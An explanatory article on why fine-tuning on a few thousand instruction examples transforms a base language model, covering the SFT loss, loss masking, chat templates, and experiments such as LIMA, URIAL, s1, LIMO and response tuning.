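# Why fine-tuning on a few thousand instruction examples changes a language model so much, and what loss masking and chat templates contribute

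## What is instruction tuning, and what is surprising about it?

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and train it further on examples that pair a request with a good answer. Afterwards the model can answer many kinds of requests, including kinds the examples didn't cover. This stage takes much less time and money than the training before it, and in published experiments as few as a thousand examples have been enough. Since 2022, researchers have offered competing explanations for why so few examples change the model's behavior so much.

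### The base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the textbook's example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for "your" and "that". To produce any text, including a chatbot's replies, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

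The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. After every batch, the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text. The model acquires knowledge as a by-product, because it can only give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if its parameters hold some information about English literature. The model at the end of pretraining, before any training on example conversations, is called the base model.

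Pretraining teaches a base model only to predict what tends to follow a given text in documents. Given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the model might continue with a recipe. But the line could also belong to a list of requests, so the model might produce another request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Give me a recipe for cake" as an example of the sort of continuation that instruction tuning has to discourage. The line could also open a forum post, in which case the model might add that eight people are coming and one of them cannot eat eggs. Sometimes the model just repeats the request.

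Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of their textbook, reprint two real failures of this kind from early work with GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Size alone does not fix the problem. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with the correct answer, George W. Bush, but gave no sign that the answer was over and continued through the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model fully trained as an assistant, replied to the same words with two sentences and stopped.

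A base model can answer questions, and sometimes does. The web has many lists of frequently asked questions, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that the correct answer is a very probable continuation of a question followed by "A:". But an answer is one of several possible continuations, and small details of the wording determine which one the model produces.

### The training step

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is further training of a pretrained model to predict the tokens of example texts that its developers have chosen. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Software joins the two parts into one string and adds markers that show whose words are whose. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues used, a tiramisu example would look like this, with the markers spelled out in words:

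> (start of text) (user) Give me a recipe for tiramisu. (assistant) Beat four egg yolks with the sugar, then fold in the mascarpone. (end of text)

The rule that builds such a string is the chat template. Write $x$ for the prompt, meaning everything up to and including the assistant marker, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, the last of which is the end marker. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the loss on this one pair is

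$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. In words: look up the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative logarithm, and average. If a response had only three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01, their losses would be 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61, with an average of 1.80. The third token accounts for most of that. Training pushes hardest where the model gave the right token little chance, and hardly at all where the base model would have written the same thing anyway.

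The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the example, not from the model's own output, so software can score every position in a single pass over the string. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, describes this as a shift by one token, where the target at each position is the token that follows it. The sum above covers only the response because developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, which is called loss masking.

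Otherwise the objective is the same as in pretraining, with no term for helpfulness or obedience. According to Lambert, the differences are in the data and the size of the steps. The instruction dataset is much smaller than the pretraining one. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, the developers used pretraining batches of 1,024 rows, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and SFT batches of 256 prompts. They also lowered the peak learning rate, a factor that scales every adjustment to the parameters, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

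### Where the step sits today

Current models go through a longer sequence of stages. UC Berkeley's *Post-training* (2026), a set of course slides, places mid-training after pretraining. Mid-training typically keeps the next-token objective but uses a higher-quality subset of the data and a different learning-rate schedule. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers and is updated using a score for each one. The score may come from a model of human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a check on whether the answer is correct. These later stages can take a lot of compute. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Supervised fine-tuning has also grown, and Lambert recommends around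 a million prompts as a foundation for the stages that follow.

An assistant built in 2026 therefore shows the combined effect of everything in that sequence, and nobody can tell from its behaviour what a few thousand examples would have done alone. Even its base model may already have had some instruction tuning, since Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly mixing instruction data into pretraining. An older, simpler case isolates the effect better.

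### The puzzle in numbers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

The 1,000 examples total about 750,000 tokens. About 400 are questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 are wikiHow articles with the title as the prompt, and 150 are stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Based on the average lengths they report, roughly nine-tenths of the tokens are in the responses, and the wikiHow articles alone make up about half of the response text.

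Each parameter update used a batch of 32 examples, so a full pass over the data, called an epoch, took about 31 updates, and the whole run of 15 epochs took about 470. The final model had fewer updates than that, roughly 156 to 312, because Zhou and colleagues picked a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They chose it by hand using 50 held-out prompts, because perplexity (the exponential of the loss) did not track the quality of the answers.

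By comparison, Meta pretrained the base model for about 350,000 updates. This figure comes from dividing the token count by the batch size, both given in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023).

| | Pretraining LLaMA 65B | Fine-tuning LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training set | 1.4 trillion | about 750,000 |
| Passes over the data | about one for most sources | 15, with the checkpoint from between the 5th and 10th |
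| Tokens per update | 4 million | about 24,000 |
| Updates | about 350,000 | about 470 |
| Highest learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The pretraining corpus is about 1.9 million times the size of LIMA's training set. All thousand examples together would fill less than a fifth of one pretraining batch. Touvron and colleagues trained for about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, each of which processed around 380 tokens a second. At that speed, the same GPUs would process LIMA's examples in one second.

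The ratio of tokens may exaggerate how small the fine-tuning was, since it went over its data many times and in much smaller batches, but the fine-tuning was tiny by other measures too. Pretraining made about 750 times as many updates, and the fine-tuning updates were also smaller. Both runs used AdamW, an optimiser that typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a rough upper limit on how far any parameter can move. For LIMA's full run, that limit was around one ten-thousandth of the limit for pretraining.

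The pretraining data also already contained text like the instruction examples. Touvron and colleagues had included the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, with the answers to each question sorted from the highest score to the lowest. These sites made up 2% of the corpus, or about 28 billion tokens of questions and answers, which is some 37,000 times as much text as all of LIMA. A lack of exposure to answered questions is therefore unlikely to be the reason a base model doesn't behave like an assistant.

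The figure of 1,000 examples is somewhat less surprising given how carefully they were prepared. From Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, and removed any that were too short or too long, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They also wrote 200 responses themselves in a uniform tone. Such careful selection can make each example more useful than one drawn at random from the same sites, but the amount of training was still small.

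OpenAI had met a milder version of the puzzle a year earlier. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations and rankings, and suggested that this process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so had little capacity to teach anything new. The argument is much stronger for LIMA, whose tuning data amounted to about 0.00005% of its pretraining data. But using so little data only limits how much a model can learn in tuning, and doesn't show what it learns. The best-known proposal about that is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

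## How much does behaviour change after a few thousand examples?

In the LIMA experiment, fine-tuning on a thousand examples turned a base model into an assistant that could compete with some commercial systems of early 2023 but lost to the best of them. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 300 new prompts, taking 70 from Reddit question titles and writing the other 230 themselves. Different groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but they admit that the groups had been in close contact and shared some assumptions.

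LIMA and five other models each produced one answer per prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. Four of the other models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhou and colleagues made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning LIMA's LLaMA base model on 52,000 other examples. The crowd workers rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003.

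These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour. A forum post titled *MetaAI*, with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", reports the ties separately. It also estimates how often LIMA would have won if the judges had been forced to choose, by treating each preference as a random value from a normal distribution and a tie as a value too close to the middle to count as a win for either side.

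| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Rival preferred | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The 43% figure counts ties in LIMA's favour. If they are counted in GPT-4's favour, GPT-4's answers were equal or better 82% of the time. The 43% figure is therefore correct but misleading, and LIMA was plainly the weaker model. As one reader replied under the post, though, GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, which makes it a hard standard. The case for small datasets also doesn't depend on LIMA matching GPT-4. The comparison with Alpaca matters more, because both models started from the same parameters and LIMA clearly did better with 1/52 as many examples.

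The researchers also rated 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them with another model's. They judged 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures. Most of these prompts resembled some training example in format, so the researchers collected 20 that did not, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. Nine of those answers were excellent, seven adequate and four failures. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but LIMA did about as well on them as on prompts whose format resembled its training examples.

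### How many examples, and which ones

Zhou and colleagues then tested how the variety, quality and quantity of the training data affect the answers. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA because it takes less compute to train, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, which are less varied because every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised grades by about half a point. Repeatedly doubling the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times the smallest set, didn't improve the grades.

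The result on quantity is the most striking of the three and needs the most careful interpretation. All the extra examples came from one source, so the larger sets mostly added similar examples. The grader's instructions also reserved the top mark for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn this formatting very quickly, and after that the scale can show little other improvement. Later researchers found other measures on which scores keep rising with more data.

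In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. Most runs used 1,000 examples drawn at random from one dataset. They also trained three of the base models on 20,000 examples, but this did not consistently improve accuracy over the smaller sets.

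That agrees with LIMA on quantity, but their findings on quality support it less. LIMA's hand-picked examples had no substantial advantage over random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two datasets written by other language models. Careful selection by people may therefore matter less than Zhou and colleagues believed, at least when the alternative is fluent machine-written answers rather than raw forum posts. The choice of dataset still mattered, because a thousand examples from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks.

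Harada and colleagues found that the best predictor of improvement was the training data's perplexity under the base model. Datasets helped more when the base model already gave their text a high probability. Similarity between the subjects of the training data and the test predicted much less. When they compared the fine-tuned models by the probabilities each gave to the same test questions, the models grouped by base model and only weakly by training dataset. Over successive epochs, models trained on different datasets became more similar by this measure. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning draws on what is already in the base model, although a correlation across ten datasets can't establish it.

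Ten of the twelve benchmarks in this study test knowledge, mathematics, programming or performance on exam questions. In the other two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a judge rates free-form answers, as LIMA's crowd workers did. An average over all twelve could easily hide an improvement in how much people like the answers, so the study weakens the case for careful curation but doesn't refute it.

### Thirty dialogues, six outlines and thirteen refusals

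Some of the largest changes in the LIMA experiments came from very few examples. Each of the original 1,000 training examples had only one exchange. When the researchers held ten live conversations with LIMA, it could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 conversations to the training set, ten they wrote themselves and twenty they adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts.

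The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns (36%) to 1 in 46 (2%). Comparing whole conversations, the researchers preferred the new model in seven and called the other three ties. They were grading their own model on only ten conversations, and replies within a conversation are not independent of each other. Even so, such a large fall in the failure rate is hard to explain by luck or generous grading.

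An early version of LIMA also often ignored instructions about the structure of an answer, and six more training examples were enough to fix this. Asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, the model wrote a fluent executive summary for an invented business but included none of the five parts. Zhou and colleagues then added six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with set headings. The retrained model wrote the plan under all five headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. They tried only a few prompts of this kind and printed two, so this is an illustration more than a measurement. The model could already write about marketing, and the new examples got it to follow the requested outline.

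The evidence on safety is weaker. The training set included 13 harmful or toxic requests, with answers that partly or fully refused and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one failure, a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it. The researchers didn't report results for a version trained without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how much of the safe behaviour came from them. Some may have come from the Stack Exchange and wikiHow answers in the training set, which are mostly civil.

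*MetaAI* raises two further objections. Nobody ran the 30 prompts on GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so the 80% can't be compared with results for those models. The post also says that reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to make abusive or dangerous answers rare, and a vote on one answer per prompt can hardly show how often a model gives them. A model that writes slightly better answers but abuses one user in ten could win such a vote.

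Zhou and colleagues concede part of this, writing that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. One commenter defended them by arguing that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not imply that bad answers will disappear. That seems a correct reading of the hypothesis, but it does not answer the practical objection. LIMA gave unsafe answers to four of ten malicious requests, so the experiment shows a change in what the model usually does but gives little reason to rely on that change.

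### Behaviour beside ability

The same post criticises the LIMA paper for including no standard benchmark tests. A year later, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran some for *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, a study of whether to include the prompt in the loss. For comparison, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 1,030 LIMA examples in the ordinary way. They tested it alongside the base model and Meta's chat version, which was trained using reinforcement learning and far more data.

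| | Llama-2-7B base | Tuned on LIMA | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 1.16 | 4.77 | 6.63 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate (%) | 0.01 | 33.06 | 79.04 |
| Mean of 18 standard tasks | 49.32 | 48.79 | 49.15 |
| Understanding and knowledge | 63.91 | 63.92 | 63.42 |
| Multilingual tasks | 61.99 | 58.29 | 55.15 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 75.86 | 71.96 | 70.28 |
| Mathematics and code | 13.32 | 16.01 | 15.33 |
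| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult mixed tasks) | 38.80 | 39.27 | 38.92 |
| Safety and helpfulness | 42.03 | 43.29 | 51.79 |

The first two rows measure behaviour. In MT-Bench, a strong language model grades answers to 80 two-part questions. AlpacaEval 1.0 reports a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to DaVinci003's. The base model scores near the minimum on both. Fine-tuning on 1,030 examples closes about two-thirds of the gap to Meta's chat version on MT-Bench and about two-fifths on AlpacaEval.

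Average scores on the standard tasks hardly change. These tasks measure something different, often without testing the model's behaviour. When Touvron and colleagues tested the first LLaMA on multiple-choice questions, for instance, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options and counted the most probable one as its answer. A base model can do well on such a test without writing a usable answer. On MT-Bench, a model that answers a question with three more questions gets a very low mark however much it knows. So part of the jump from 1.16 to 4.77 reflects a low starting score that a model can improve on with fairly little change.

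The steady mean also hides changes in some of the six categories it averages. After LIMA tuning, commonsense reasoning and multilingual tasks each fell by almost four points, while mathematics and code rose by nearly three. Meta's much longer training lowered scores further in the two categories that fell, but it raised the safety score by almost ten points, compared with little more than one for LIMA's examples. That supports the critics' view that a thousand examples can't replace the later stages of training.

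Other, larger datasets in the same study did worse. After training on 5,305 examples selected from Alpaca, the model scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, and its mean score on standard tasks fell to 45.29. Another set of 13,533 examples, chosen to help with exam questions, produced an AlpacaEval win rate of only 4.42%. LIMA's examples therefore beat a selection from Alpaca on this model, but Harada and colleagues did not find this across the newer models they tested. The advantage of careful curation seems to depend on the base model and the test.

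It's hard to tell how much of this material the base model had already seen. Meta broke down the original LLaMA's pretraining text by source, including Stack Exchange. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that Llama 2's pretraining data is described only as a new mix of publicly available data.

### The same recipe for reasoning

In early 2025 two groups applied the idea to competition mathematics, where most developers assumed a model needed tens of thousands of examples or large-scale reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each, and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics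 competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the software stopped the model from finishing early and appended "Wait" to keep it working.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 problems filtered from tens of millions. They report that its score on the same competition, AIME, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Scores also rose on Chinese exam questions, although the training data contained no Chinese problems. By contrast, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from an existing mathematics dataset lowered the AIME score to 6.5%.

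The same starting model scored 26.7% in one paper and 16.5% in the other. The competition has only 30 problems, and the two groups sampled answers differently, so differences of a few points mean little. In *s1*, for example, training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the 50.0% from the selected thousand. A randomly chosen thousand gave 36.7%. The gains over the starting model are too large for this noise to explain, and they also appear on larger tests. On 500 problems from another competition set, *s1* reports a rise from 84.0% to 92.6%.

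According to an automatic grader, only 53.6% of the worked solutions in the *s1* training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. The examples probably taught the model little new mathematics, but they could still teach it to write at length, check its steps and go back when something fails. The researchers propose that pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

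Both experiments used more text than their example counts suggest, because reasoning examples are long. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives averages of 5,058 tokens per example for *s1* and 7,126 for LIMO. Each dataset therefore has five to six million tokens, around seven or eight times as much text as LIMA. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's. Its examples average about 10,000 tokens.

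The starting model matters even more. LIMA began from a base model, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, including specialised mathematics data and synthetic problems written by earlier models. Alibaba then fine-tuned it on more than a million supervised examples, some with step-by-step mathematical solutions, and applied two stages of reinforcement learning. The thousand examples in *s1* therefore came after roughly a thousand times as many others, many of them closely related. They changed how long and how carefully an already capable model worked on a problem.

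Ye and colleagues tested the importance of this preparation by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Alibaba had changed the pretraining data between the two versions, particularly for mathematics and code, and Ye and colleagues conclude that a few examples work only when the model already has the knowledge it needs. Alibaba had also changed the later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does rule out the idea that the 817 examples supply the skill on their own.

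Another possibility is that Qwen models had already seen the test questions or close copies of them. Lambert calls this kind of contamination a substantial confounder in early reinforcement-learning research on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, where scores sometimes rose even when the model received random rewards. Muennighoff and colleagues removed overlaps between their own examples and the tests, but they had no control over Alibaba's pretraining data. Results from another family of models ease this concern slightly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that an adaptation that takes only 4,358 bits to write down, about as much as a short paragraph, brought the base model OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems.

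Models with high scores can also be unreliable in the way critics suspected of LIMA. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of whether models could recover from misleading steps inserted into their reasoning. LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model recovered worst of those compared, although it did well without the inserted steps. In a follow-up with 3-billion-parameter models, training on 600 or 800 LIMO examples made recovery erratic, though not always worse. Checkpoints with similar benchmark scores differed widely in how well they recovered, while models trained on 8,000 or more examples varied very little.

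## How close was the base model to answering already?

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples barely changes a model's parameters, so its large effect suggests that the base model was already close to answering. In 2023 and 2024, several groups tried to measure how close. Some compared a base model with its tuned version word by word. Others tried to get answers from a base model without ordinary instruction tuning, either by prompting it or by fine-tuning it on answers without their questions or on a few hundred poems.

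### Comparing two models word by word

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write a full answer to each question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked in the base model's probabilities.

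Write $q$ for the question and $o_1, \dots, o_T$ for the tokens of the tuned model's answer. The base rank at position $t$ is

$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{w : p_{\text{base}}(w \mid q, o_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}$$

which is one plus the number of tokens that the base model makes more probable than the tuned model's choice. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if this rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more. Their name for the overall difference between the two models' probabilities is token distribution shift.

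"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares Llama-2-7B with Meta's chat version of it on 1,000 prompts. Although the chat model was heavily tuned, most of its token choices matched the base model's, which ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The paper also tests Vicuna, another tuned version of Llama 2, and the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Across the three pairs, it reports that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, meaning they fell outside the base model's top three. Its conclusion gives 5% to 8%, which fits the 92.2% better.

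The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They often included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", as well as polite openings such as "Thank" and "Hello" and the words that begin a refusal. Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one example, the base model gave its top rank to the correct answer, the Chihuahua, and to most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the base model's average rank for the tuned model's token fell below 5, and towards the end its probability for that token could be close to 1.

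A made-up example shows how so few changed tokens can matter so much. Suppose a base model receives "Give me a recipe for tiramisu." It assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Give", which would begin another request, 0.25 to "I" and 0.10 to "My", which would begin a forum post, and 0.05 to "Here", which would begin a recipe. After "Here", it would write the other 99 tokens of a good recipe just as a tuned model would. This model never produces the recipe with greedy decoding, and does so about one time in twenty with random sampling. If tuning raises the probability of "Here" to 0.95 and changes nothing else, random sampling produces the recipe 19 times out of 20, although 99 of its 100 tokens are unshifted. The loss on "Here" drops from 3.00 to 0.05, but the average loss over the whole answer drops by only 0.03.

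Real answers have more than one such turning point. The chat model's answers averaged 247 words. If 7.8% of tokens are shifted, an answer of that length has at least 19 shifted tokens, and the base model would have picked a different token in at least 55 places.

The method has a serious limit because the base model always starts from the tuned model's own words. In the tiramisu example, it is given "Here". So the 77.7% doesn't measure how much of the answer the base model would write on its own. It might go wrong at the first token and end up writing a forum post, a path the method never tests. Some of the agreement is also easy to get, because any competent language model can finish a half-written word or a stock phrase. And if the tuned model has already set out the steps of an argument, the base model may predict the same conclusion without being able to find the steps.

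Hewitt and colleagues make a related point with chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves. It could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how. Ranks also don't show changes in confidence. A token can rank first before and after tuning while its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes a big difference when a program samples tokens at random.

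### Prompting instead of training

If a base model mainly needs the right beginning, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It starts by describing a series of conversations between a person and a helpful, honest assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer is a refusal that offers sympathy and advice. Another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the last is about renewable energy. The answers are written in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening and often a numbered list. The user's question goes at the end, and the base model continues from there.

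They collected 1,000 questions to test the prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary questions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 hostile ones for safety. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
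| Developer's own tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on two of the three models. The Llama-2-7B base model scored 2.90 with only a simple question-and-answer template, and just 3.18 with plainly written examples added. So the style of the examples and the rules in the prompt account for much of URIAL's gain. Some of the ratings reward style directly, but the factuality score also rose, from 3.14 with the template to 4.16 with URIAL, even though three examples can't contain the facts that hundreds of questions ask for.

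Prompting did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench to compare nine base models prompted with URIAL, including the base version of GPT-4, with their tuned versions. On the opening questions, URIAL scored slightly higher with Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned version scored higher in the other seven pairs, by at least one point out of ten in six of them.

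Llama-3-70B with URIAL did much worse on follow-up questions, where it scored 5.09 and the tuned version scored 8.51. Each URIAL example has only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA improved similarly after training on 30 conversations.

They also found that URIAL owed part of its success to its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. With the same settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on how much randomness was allowed in choosing tokens, while the tuned model's hardly changed. So besides reordering a few tokens, tuning must also concentrate probability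 on good continuations, so that the model still writes well when tokens are sampled at random. This makes very low scores for base models harder to interpret, because they may partly reflect the sampling settings. One example is the 1.16 that Llama-2-7B received on MT-Bench in the loss-masking study by Shi and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues then used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on opening questions with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better with both models, even though each example contained only one exchange.

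Prompting can therefore do much of what a small amount of fine-tuning does, which is good evidence that the base model was close to answering. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples seems to add something that prompting can't, particularly in longer conversations.

### Training on answers alone

The same study includes a small experiment on which parts of URIAL's three examples matter. When the researchers deleted the questions and kept only the answers, scores on the opening questions hardly fell, from 6.99 to 6.94 with Mistral and from 6.95 to 6.83 with Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the questions and deleting the answers gave lower scores than using no examples. Pairing each answer with the wrong question also lowered scores. With six examples the questions mattered more, and removing them lowered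 Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 0.8 points.

Hewitt and colleagues found the same result in fine-tuning, with much larger datasets. Their method, response tuning, trained a model on only the responses from the 1,030 LIMA examples. The training step was otherwise the same as in ordinary instruction tuning. Without the instructions, the model can only learn what good responses look like in general, not which response belongs to which request. They then tested the model with real instructions in the user's turn, which had always been empty in training.

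An automatic judge from AlpacaEval compared the response-tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on the full LIMA examples. After a correction for length, a 50% win rate would mean that the two models were equally good. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, an open model from early 2024, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. All are averages over five training runs.

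One possible explanation is that the responses revealed the questions. An answer that begins "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects", for example, largely restates its question. A check with GPT-4 found that 99 of the 1,030 responses began by restating the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite these and retrained OLMo. Response tuning still won 43.3% of comparisons, although results varied more from run to run. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers with meaningless letters also made little difference.

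If training never shows the model how to match answers to questions, the base model must already know how. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues define the response-ranking capability. Take two unrelated pairs, an instruction $x$ with its response $y$ and an instruction $x'$ with its response $y'$. A model has the capability for these pairs if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

which means that it gives the right response a higher probability than a good response to something else. Guessing at random would succeed half the time. On pairs from the Alpaca dataset the Llama-2-7B base model succeeded 80.4% of the time and the version tuned on LIMA 77.4%. For OLMo the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. So tuning didn't improve this ability at all, and may have slightly weakened it in Llama. Both models fail on a fifth of the pairs or more, but the test is a little unfair to them. It compares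 the probabilities of whole responses, and a short wrong response can easily be more probable than a long right one.

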